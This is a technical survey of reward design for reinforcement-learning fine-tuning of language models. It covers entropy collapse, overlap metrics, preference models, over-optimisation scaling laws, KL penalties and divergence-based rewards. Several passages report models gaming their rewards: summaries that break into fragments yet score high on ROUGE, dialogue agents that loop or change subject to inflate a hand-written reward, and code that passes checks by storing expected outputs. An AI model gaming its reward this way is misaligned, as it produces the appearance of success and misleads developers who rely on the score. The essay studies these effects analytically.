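Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the next token, it is the average of −log p over the possible tokens, weighted by each token's probability p, and it is zero when one token is certain. With natural logarithms, a distribution of 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three tokens has an entropy of about 0.80. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces it to about 0.35.

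In the translation experiment by Choshen and colleagues, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during REINFORCE training. In their simulation with graded rewards, it fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, which made the model nearly deterministic. Even one step with a constant reward reduced entropy from 2.9 to 2.85 on average. Kiegeland and Kreutzer slowed the sharpening of the model's distribution by sampling at a temperature of 1.2. For the model already trained on talks, the top token's average probability rose by 17 per cent instead of 25, and BLEU was almost the same.

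For reasoning models, pass@k gives indirect evidence of the same decline. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 kept falling during training while pass@1 rose.

Some of this loss follows from the objective itself, which rewards a model for repeating its best answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to GRPO to counter this. Each solution in a sampled group gets a target share, exp(r/α)/Σ exp(r/α), which grows with its reward r. The parameter α sets how strongly the better solutions dominate. The method computes the model's own shares from its average log-probability per token and penalises the squared difference between these and the targets. Two solutions with equal rewards get equal targets, so the term penalises the model for abandoning one of them.

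Li and colleagues tested the method on problems with many valid solutions of differing quality, such as planning a short route through many cities. Solution quality relative to a strong conventional solver rose from 40.1 to 43.9 per cent. However, the method can only preserve solutions that the model samples, because each target covers a single group.

### Rare but real human replies

The model may almost never write the reply a person actually gave. Suppose that reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and training samples eight replies to the prompt on each of ten passes through the data. The chance that the reply appears is about 0.8 per cent. If it never appears, no reward can favour it, and every update that makes a sampled reply more likely takes probability away from the others.

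REINFORCE can learn a rare kind of reply more easily than a rare exact wording. Prompts share the model's parameters, so learning from one employee's refusal may also make the model more likely to refuse on other prompts. In one pass over 10,000 prompts with eight samples each, a kind of reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about eight times, which is still little to learn from, especially if the reward is noisy.

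Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem, because it raises the probability of every recorded human reply, even one the model would never have sampled. The warm start is therefore especially important for human-like text, and it should give uncommon kinds of reply a reasonable probability before REINFORCE begins. Where real replies are available, the model may also learn more from them than from a score. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment on unfamiliar texts, supervised fine-tuning beat every reward-based method.

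Keeping a likelihood term during REINFORCE limits the loss of rare replies but doesn't prevent it. In the example of the manager's staff, 60 per cent agree to cover Saturday. If the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", REINFORCE alone drives the probability of "yes" towards 1. With the likelihood weight of 0.3 that worked best in translation, the mixed loss is lowest when that probability is about 0.87, so the model still answers "no", but only a third as often as the staff do.

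The average reward wouldn't reveal this loss. A developer could adapt pass@k to detect it, by sampling many replies to each prompt and measuring the share of prompts for which at least one reply matches the meaning of what the person actually wrote. If that share falls while the average reward rises, training is removing replies that people really write from the range the model produces.

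## Metrics, preference models and checkers as rewards

A warm-started model writes texts worth comparing, and the reward determines which ones training favours. Most rewards in use score one text at a time. Developers get them by counting the words a text shares with a reference, writing a formula, modelling people's preferences, or running a program that checks an answer. Each of these rewards is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy but not what it stands for.

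### Overlap with a reference text

BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures the share of the output's one- to four-word sequences that also appear in a human translation, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The ROUGE scores for summaries compare the output with a human summary, using the number of single words they share (ROUGE-1), the number of word pairs they share (ROUGE-2) or the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order (ROUGE-L).

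BLEU suits whole collections of text better than single sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is the number of one- to four-word sequences that the output and the reference share, divided by the total number of such sequences in whichever text has more.

Suppose one of the manager's staff really answered, "Sorry I can't work this Saturday." This reply contains 18 sequences of one to four words. The reply "Sorry I can work this Saturday" also contains 18 and shares 9 of them, so it scores 0.5 although it means the opposite. "No, my son has football" declines the shift too, but it scores 0 because it shares none of the sequences.

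Overlap measures quality better in translation, where the source sentence limits the range of good outputs. Wu and colleagues trained English-to-French models by maximum likelihood and then by REINFORCE with GLEU as the reward, keeping a small likelihood term in the objective. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Both neural systems in the table combine eight models.

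| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Maximum likelihood | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Maximum likelihood, then REINFORCE | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

REINFORCE raised BLEU by 0.81 points, but the human rating didn't improve. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small, that the gain was too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what raters value. In the first two rows, a difference of 3.35 points in BLEU went with a difference of 0.59 points in human rating, so BLEU does track quality over larger gaps. At that rate, the gain from REINFORCE should have raised the human rating by about 0.14 points.

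A simpler change, adjusting the beam search, produced some of the same gain. On development data, REINFORCE raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with plain beam search. When the search also corrected for length and for untranslated parts of the source, REINFORCE raised the best score from 31.4 to 32.2. Google did not use REINFORCE in its experiments on production data.

Summarisation gave a clearer case of reward hacking. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward and the greedy output's score as the baseline. For 100 articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for how well it captured the important parts of the article.

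| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| REINFORCE on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L wrote the least readable summaries, which often broke into fragments towards the end. One about a Formula 1 race finished with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." Its ROUGE-1 was 50.00, while the maximum-likelihood model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. ROUGE can count matching words even when a sentence is incomplete. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

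Adding the likelihood loss repaired the damage and kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1. Likelihood measures how plausible each word is after the ones before it, which ROUGE does not. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that on these human ratings, a language model's score tracked readability better than ROUGE but relevance worse. Scores based on question answering tracked both better than ROUGE. Other researchers kept ROUGE and added rewards for what it leaves out. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) describes one system with extra rewards for including the important points and for following logically from the source.

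### Rewards written by hand

Overlap metrics are poorly suited to conversation because so many different replies are possible that a good one can share few words with the reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) reports BLEU scores between 1.17 and 1.44 for three models' replies to lines of film dialogue, compared with the real next line. Li and colleagues objected to maximum likelihood because it produced generic replies such as "I don't know", which are common in the data and fit almost any context. They designed a reward with three terms for each turn in a conversation.

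The first term measures how easy the turn is to answer. It is higher when an ordinary dialogue model assigns low probability to eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", after the turn. The second term rewards new information. It is −log of the cosine similarity between the network's representations of the speaker's last turn and the new one. The third rewards coherence. It is the average log-probability per token of the new turn given the conversation so far, plus that of the previous turn given the new one. A model trained to predict a turn from the one that follows it computes the second probability. The three terms are weighted 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

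Two copies of the model talked to each other, for two turns at first and later for up to five, and were trained with REINFORCE on the total reward. The trained model's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average before they became dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 for the model it started from and 2.68 for a maximum-likelihood model. This comparison favours the trained model, because its reward also penalised dullness. In a more independent test, human judges preferred the trained model's whole conversations in 72 per cent of cases and the starting model's in 12 per cent. For single replies, the figures were closer, at 40 and 36 per cent.

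The model's behaviour also raised the reward in ways its designers hadn't intended. It tended to end its turns with a question, and it sometimes changed the subject. The second term encourages changes of subject, since lowering the similarity from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.25 · ln 5, or about 0.40, to the reward. In one simulated conversation, the speakers kept repeating three lines, in which one asked for an age, the other gave an age and asked for a name, and the first gave a name. The reward compared only each speaker's consecutive turns, which were never identical because the two speakers alternated through three lines.

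Li and colleagues conclude that no hand-written reward can cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards should ideally come from people. A reward that penalises "I don't know" also makes text less human-like, because the model then says it less often than people do.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

People find it hard to give a text a consistent score but can usually say which of two they prefer. A preference model, or reward model, turns such choices into a number r for each text. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

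P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The reward model, r, is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent. Training minimises −log of the probability given to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Only differences in r affect the loss, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it.

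A preference model learns which texts people prefer, not how often they write them. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer "Sure, what time?" to "Sorry, can't" as an answer to the manager. The reward difference is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, whether the staff declined 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. REINFORCE on this reward alone would train the language model never to decline. Developers could instead ask raters which reply sounds more like a real person's. That would suit the aim better, but raters would still be comparing individual replies, and their answers wouldn't show how often people write each one.

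### Over-optimisation

A preference model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it makes mistakes, and training a text generator against it can exploit them. Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better text in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a text generator against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

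The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula is

R = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning with PPO it is

R = d(α − β log d).

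Here α is the initial benefit and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at d = 2.5 and the gain is gone at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data for n up to 1,000 and tested it at n up to 60,000, where it still held.

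Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger text generator gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the generator directly on preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as judged by GPT-4, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. Training exploited length, among other features. Adding a correction for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

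The most recent measurements of how much more data helps are in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons M ranges from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score attainable with a proxy grew roughly with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost as well, but formulas with √M or M fitted clearly worse.

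Their theory explains why the returns are so small. Suppose the gold scores of possible texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point can then improve the average score by at most σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the improvement. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, of which a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt, so the data can support at most about the best of 2pM random draws. That is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the average. The smaller limit applies, so K should grow with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one leaves the policy more room to exploit errors.

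Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a generator, but selected or reweighted texts that a fixed model had already written. The shape of the curves is therefore better established than the point at which a given system trained on real preferences will start to get worse.

### Loss of variety

Maximising an average reward reduces variety even if the preference model is perfect. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human feedback, lists low entropy as a characteristic of models trained this way. It adds that pretrained models' probabilities often match how often things are true, and that preference training can destroy this match by shifting probability towards the most likely answers.

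In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the post-trained model Qwen3-8B named about 18 different shades in 100 answers to the prompt "Name a shade of blue". This count doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from preference training, which is only one stage of post-training, and there is no count from before post-training to compare it with.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed more broadly that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. In its best-known example, answers to a request for a metaphor about time supposedly fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the answers with several methods and did not find two clusters. They also criticised the baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated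 prompts, because answers to the same prompt naturally resemble one another more. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. For human-like text, the relevant baseline is how much people's answers to the same prompt vary.

One remedy is to reward variety directly. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* samples six replies to each prompt, each with a different role number in the instructions. The more a reply differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five, the larger its bonus. Only replies above a quality threshold get the bonus, because nonsense would also count as different. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching to another language and mentioning the role number, all of which could raise measured variety without making the replies more useful. After training, the model named 40 shades of blue in 100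 answers, and its average score on general ability tests rose by 10.3 percentage points.

This bonus is also a proxy, and a poor one for human-like text. If 60 per cent of the staff agree to work on Saturday, six realistic replies will usually include several that mean much the same thing, and the bonus is low for those replies. More variety makes a model more human-like only until it varies as much as people do.

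### Programs that check answers

A program can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code on test inputs. Such checks work well as rewards because passing them is very close to what the developer wants. They also ignore style, so a model gains nothing from sounding confident or writing at length unless that helps it reach the right answer.

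Checkers can still reward faulty reasoning and incorrect programs. A random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, even if the reasoning given for it is wrong. A program meant to sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected outputs. Developers can prevent many of these errors with more tests, hidden tests or problems whose answers are hard to guess.

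In ordinary conversation, a question like "Can you cover Saturday?" has no correct answer for a program to check against, and the same reply can be typical of one employee and very unlike another. A program can check that a reply is short, in English and free of headings, but many replies that nobody would write pass those checks. The closest substitute for a correctness check is to compare the reply with what the person actually wrote. The two almost never match exactly, and judging whether differently worded replies mean the same thing takes another model, which also makes mistakes.

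### How far to trust a proxy

A score can match human judgements on nearly every ordinary text and still fail as a reward, because training changes which texts the model writes. Suppose one in 10,000 of the model's texts is a meaningless fragment that gets the highest possible score. A developer who checks 100 random texts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 samples would select it about once in 2,500 attempts, but choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 would select it about 63 per cent of the time. REINFORCE gradually makes the fragment more common, because each time the model writes it, the update increases its probability.

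Random noise in the score does less harm. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy is an increase in the gold score. The gold score would keep rising as optimisation continued. In their experiments it fell, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as large mistakes on unusual texts.

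Defenders of proxies can point to the first part of the same curves, where optimising the proxy does improve the gold score. The task is then to limit the optimisation. Developers can stop early, keep a likelihood term as Paulus and colleagues did, or subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength c, the reward becomes

R(y) − c · log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where p₀ is the starting model. If c is 0.1, a text that the model has become 100 times as likely to write loses 0.46. On average, the penalty is c times the reverse KL divergence from the starting model, and the best policy under it is the starting distribution reweighted towards high-scoring texts.

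The evidence for limiting the optimisation is good, but the evidence for this penalty is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and at a given distance from the starting model the score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The summarisation results are more encouraging, because the model trained with both losses beat the maximum-likelihood model on readability and relevance as well as on ROUGE. Its extra loss came from human-written summaries, while the penalty only keeps the model close to where it started.

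A developer also needs to know when to stop training, and the proxy score can't show this because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could score outputs with the gold model at every step, but the developer of a real system has to collect new human judgments during training.

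## Why a fixed score cannot specify a human-like distribution

Almost all the rewards described so far give a text the same score no matter how often the model writes it. For this reason alone, they cannot produce a human-like distribution, even if every score is perfect.

### Expected reward is linear

If R stays fixed, the expected reward J = Σ p(y) · R(y) is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it can't exceed the largest R(y). It reaches that maximum when all the probability lies on the top-scoring texts, however the model divides it among them.

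Suppose people answer a question with "yeah" 70 per cent of the time and "yes" 30 per cent. Let p be the probability that the model says "yeah", and let each word's reward be its share among people. Then

J = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

A model that matches people's 70/30 split between "yeah" and "yes" has an expected reward of 0.58, while one that always says "yeah" has 0.7, so training ends at 100 per cent "yeah". If "yes" had the higher reward, training would end at 100 per cent "yes". With equal rewards, the expected reward J is the same for every probability p of saying "yeah", so 70/30 is no better than 50/50 or 100/0.

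The same holds for any number of texts. A varied human distribution can be optimal only if everything people write earns the same top score. In that case every other distribution over those texts is optimal too, so the human distribution is never the unique optimum. Better raters or a larger preference model can't change this, because they only change the values of R.

A developer might start from a model that already writes like people and give every acceptable text a reward of 1. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded texts by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. But real updates rely on samples. If a batch contains too many "yeah"s, the model shifts towards "yeah", and the next batch comes from the shifted model. When every text earns 1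 and there is no baseline, the parameters do not change on average, but the noise builds up over many updates. Under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, the expected entropy then falls. The proof also covers a reward of −1 for every text. A group baseline stops this drift when all rewards in the group are equal, but not when the group also contains failures.

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) report such a drift in *MaD-RL*. They started with models that solved mathematics problems about equally often in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French, and rewarded only correct answers. After training, the models wrote mostly in Chinese on the school problems in GSM8K and mostly in Spanish on the competition problems in MATH. Accuracy differs between languages, so the reward may have caused part of the shift.

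### The probability of a text as its reward

One could also use log P(y) as the reward, where P is a model trained on human text. Even if P matched people perfectly, this would still be a fixed score. In the example, "yeah" scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 and "yes" scores ln 0.3 = −1.20. People's own mixture averages −0.61, so a model that always says "yeah" scores higher than people do. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, points out that the best model under this reward always produces the single most likely output.

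For longer texts, the most likely output is often something people almost never write. Suppose a person answers ten such questions independently. The most likely sequence is ten "yeah"s, but only about 3 per cent of people would produce it. With 100 questions, the chance is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Each sequence with some "yes"es is less likely, but there are so many of them that they make up nearly all human text. Arora and colleagues measured a related effect, the narrow vocabulary of GPT-2 under greedy decoding.

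*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses likelihood as part of the reward for training a model to rewrite answers. It scores each rewrite by its average log-probability per token under a frozen base model, then compares that score with those of the other rewrites in its group to get a number between 0 and 1. This number depends on the group, but it is always higher for a more likely rewrite, so this part of the reward still favours the most likely one.

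### What a KL penalty changes

Subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model p₀ makes the objective nonlinear, because the reward R(y) − c · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) now depends on the model's own probabilities. To find the optimum, define

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/c) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into c · log Z − c · KL(p‖p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, so the unique optimum is p = p*. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes this optimum as an energy-based model, a distribution that gives low-energy texts more probability, with the reward as negative energy.

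The optimal model now produces varied outputs, but their distribution may not match the human one. Suppose people say "yeah" 70 per cent of the time and "yes" 30 per cent, and the starting model already does the same. If the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3 and c is 0.1, the ratio of "yeah" to "yes" is multiplied by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, from its initial value of 7/3, so the model ends at 99 per cent "yeah". With log P as the reward and c = 1, it ends at 84 per cent. Both rewards therefore move the model away from the human distribution.

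Solving the formula for R gives the reward that does lead to the human distribution P:

R(y) = c · log(P(y)/p₀(y)) + a constant.

A developer who could compute this reward would already have the human distribution. The reward also depends on the starting model. If that model says "yeah" 90 per cent of the time, the reward for "yes" has to be 1.35c higher than the reward for "yeah", although people say "yes" less often.

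A fixed score is most useful here as a filter. Suppose the starting model writes "yeah" 63 per cent of the time, "yes" 27 per cent and garbled text 10 per cent. With c = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for either word and 0 for garbled text, the garbled text almost disappears, and "yeah" ends at 70 per cent and "yes" at 30 per cent. The ratio between the two words comes entirely from the starting model.

### Sampling in proportion to the reward

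Methods based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) also aim for a varied distribution. They train a model to sample outcomes in proportion to a score, such as exp(R/c), instead of looking for the single best one. The usual loss, called trajectory balance, is

(log Z + log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − R(y)/c)².

The squared loss is zero for every text exactly when p = p*, so it has the same optimum as the KL penalty. If the samples come from the current model, the average update also points in the same direction, because differentiating the square with Z held constant gives REINFORCE on the penalised reward, with c · log Z as the baseline.

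FlowRL, an earlier method of this kind, trained a separate network to predict log Z. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's predictions with random numbers and got an average accuracy of 36.19 per cent, compared with 35.61 per cent for the trained network. Their own method estimates log Z from the texts already sampled for the prompt. This removes the need for the extra network, and it made training more stable.

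In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to discuss moral dilemmas, with a reward from a judge model that applied detailed scoring criteria. On dilemmas from realistic situations, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.37 before training, 0.54 with GRPO, 0.60 with FlowRL and 0.67 with DAPO, which maximises the reward. High-scoring answers to the dilemmas were also more alike than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems. A varied target is therefore unnecessary for a high score on such criteria, but the results don't show whether the answers varied as people's do.

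### Rewards that change with the model

A unique human optimum requires a reward that depends on how often the model already writes each kind of text. The derivation starts with a divergence D between the human distribution P and the model's distribution p. By the chain rule of calculus,

−∇D = Σ (−∂D/∂p(z)) · ∇p(z),

where z runs over the possible texts or categories of text. This is the REINFORCE gradient for a reward of −∂D/∂p(z). The training program computes this reward from the current model, treats it as a constant during the update, and recomputes it afterwards. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing on average, so Kulkarni and colleagues choose constants that make every reward zero when the model matches the target.

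Squared error, ½ Σ (p(z) − P(z))², gives the reward P(z) − p(z). The forward KL, Σ P(z) · log(P(z)/p(z)), gives P(z)/p(z) − 1. The reverse KL, Σ p(z) · log(p(z)/P(z)), gives log P(z) − log p(z). The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of P and p from their midpoint M = (P + p)/2, gives ½(log M(z) − log p(z)).

The table gives the rewards for a model that outputs "yeah" 90 per cent of the time, when people say it 70 per cent of the time. The last column is the gradient with respect to a single parameter θ, where p = sigmoid(θ) is the probability of "yeah".

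| Divergence | Reward for "yeah" | Reward for "yes" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.036 |
| Forward KL | −0.22 | +2.00 | −0.200 |
| Reverse KL | −0.25 | +1.10 | −0.121 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.06 | +0.35 | −0.036 |

All four lower the probability of "yeah", although it is still the more common answer among people. If the model produced "yeah" only 50 per cent of the time, the signs would reverse.

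The rewards differ most when the model almost never gives an answer. If it says "yes" once in 1,000 times, the reward for "yes" is 0.30 under squared error, 2.5 under Jensen-Shannon, 5.7 under the reverse KL and 299 under the forward KL. On average, the forward-KL gradient equals that of supervised fine-tuning on human answers, but fine-tuning doesn't need the model to produce a rare "yes" first.

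### Comparing with one human text

These formulas require the human proportions, and a dataset usually has only one human reply per prompt. The squared-error reward also has a version that compares pairs of texts:

R(y) = 2 · (similarity of y to the human text) − 2 · (similarity of y to another of the model's own samples).

Suppose the similarity is 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise. If the model says "yeah" 90 per cent of the time and "yes" 10 per cent, "yeah" matches the human reply 70 per cent of the time and another sample from the model 90 per cent of the time. Its average reward is 2 · (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4, and the average reward for "yes" is +0.4. These are twice the squared-error rewards, and the reward for each sample can be computed without knowing the human proportions.

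Without the second term, the average rewards would be proportional to 0.7 and 0.3, which are fixed scores, and the model would end up always replying "yeah". A reward based only on similarity to a human reference therefore favours the most typical reply, even if it measures similarity perfectly. If the second term had half the weight of the first, the optimum would be 90 per cent "yeah".

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method called energy-based fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the starting model represents each text as a list of numbers, called features, taken from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The similarity of two texts is the inner product of their feature lists. The method samples several eight-token continuations from the generator, compares them with the real continuation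 and with one another, and updates the generator by REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token of reference solutions it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy with greedy decoding | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 0.338 |
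| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 0.207 |

Rewarding correct programs made the model more accurate but moved it away from the reference solutions. Energy-based fine-tuning improved both accuracy and the fit to the reference solutions. Even without its optional likelihood loss, it had a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which minimises cross-entropy directly. On translation, its cross-entropy was 1.670, against 1.782 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.454 for a BLEU reward. On raw code without instructions, its cross-entropy was about the same as that of supervised fine-tuning (0.499 against 0.501), although its programs were more accurate.

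The method matches average features, so the features have to be rich enough to tell different distributions apart. If the only feature were length, a model that always wrote six words would match people who write two words half the time and ten words the other half. Jelassi and colleagues suppose that their long feature lists come close to ruling out such cases, but don't prove it. The tests also stop at models with 7 billion parameters, and the eight-token continuations are shorter than many chat messages.

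### Reverse or forward KL

If a model can represent the human distribution exactly, minimising any of the four divergences recovers it, so the choice between them matters when the model can't. Huszár considered a model whose samples should each pass a Turing test, in which a person judges whether a machine produced them. He assumed that a sample seems less natural the higher its surprisal, −log P(y), and that readers have an accurate sense of P. Under these assumptions, the model should minimise the average surprisal of its texts. It could do this by always producing the most likely text, so he subtracted the model's entropy from the average surprisal, which gives the reverse KL.

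Suppose 60 per cent of the manager's staff answer "yes", 39.9 per cent "no" and 0.1 per cent something garbled, and the developer has to choose between two imperfect models.

| | "yes" | "no" | Garbled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Model A | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The reverse KL is lower for model A, which almost never writes anything odd but has nearly lost the refusals. Statisticians call this behaviour mode-seeking. The forward KL is lower for model B, which keeps both answers but garbles one reply in five. This behaviour is called mode-covering, and Huszár blames it for the implausible text that maximum-likelihood models produce.

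Huszár's argument only partly supports the reverse KL. It assumes that a reader sees one text at a time and responds only to its surprisal, and the most predictable text would satisfy such a reader best. The entropy term is added separately, to encourage variety. The assumption about surprisal is also doubtful, because a long, detailed message has a much lower probability than "ok" without seeming less human. Huszár considered the reverse KL impractical, since it needs the probability of each generated text under the human distribution, and a dataset provides only samples. He proposed a weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, which a classifier trained on human and model text can help to minimise.

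Li and colleagues, whose method gives each solution in a group a target share, argue for the forward KL on the grounds that reinforcement learning reduces variety by minimising a reverse KL. Maximising the reward plus α times the entropy does minimise the reverse KL to a target proportional to exp(R/α). Ordinary reinforcement learning has no entropy term, which corresponds to letting α approach zero, where the target concentrates on the top-scoring text. This change in the target explains the loss of variety better than the direction of the KL, because minimising the forward KL to the same target would also lead to a single text.

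Minimising the forward KL requires samples from the target distribution, which are hard to get when only a reward defines the target. For human-like text, however, the target is what people write, so samples are plentiful, and maximum likelihood already minimises the forward KL on them. It is therefore reasonable to use maximum likelihood to cover the range of what people write, and a reward that changes with the model to remove text they wouldn't write.

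### On-policy distillation

The reverse-KL reward, log P(y) − log p(y), becomes practical when another model stands in for P. In on-policy distillation, a model called the student writes a text, and a usually stronger model called the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

The per-token rewards add up to the log-ratio for the whole text, so maximising them minimises the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. They also help with credit assignment. If the student gives "commence" a probability of 0.2 in a casual reply and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token gets a reward of ln(0.005), or about −5.3. A token to which both give the same probability gets a reward of 0.

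Older forms of distillation train the student on the teacher's text, which minimises the forward KL. Huang and colleagues compare the gradient noise of this method with that of on-policy distillation. When the student matches the teacher exactly, every log-ratio is zero, so on-policy distillation makes no update on any sample. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text still makes noisy updates that cancel only on average. For example, if a one-parameter student and its teacher both choose "yeah" with probability 0.7 and "yes" with probability 0.3, a sampled "yeah" gives a gradient of 0.3 and a "yes" gives −0.7, for a variance of 0.21. On-policy distillation is also less noisy when the student is close to the teacher.

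When the student often generates text to which the teacher assigns very low probability, the log-ratios become large. Under certain conditions, this makes on-policy distillation noisier than fine-tuning by an arbitrarily large factor. The teacher's probabilities may also be unreliable after an opening it would never have generated. Both problems are reasons to warm-start the student on the teacher's text before on-policy training.

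How human-like the student's text is depends on the teacher. If the teacher was trained to be a helpful assistant, the student learns an assistant's distribution of text. A teacher fine-tuned on the staff's messages would be better, but the student would also learn the teacher's mistakes about how the staff write.

### How well the divergence rewards work

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the four rewards with Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, the program samples a group of answers, sorts them into five categories and uses the category frequencies as p. One target gives each category 20 per cent. The other excludes two categories and gives the remaining three a third each.

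In the first experiment, each prompt asked for one item from a set of five, such as the oceans, so every item was a correct answer. The table shows results on new topics for the uniform target, averaged over three runs. Misfit is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target. For scale, the misfit between a 90/10 split and a 70/30 split is 0.032. Even a perfect model would average about 0.017 here because each estimate uses few answers.

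| Reward | Misfit, options listed | Invalid answers | Misfit, options not listed | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.090 | 0.7% | 0.205 | 11.3% |
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 1.9% | 0.141 | 18.1% |
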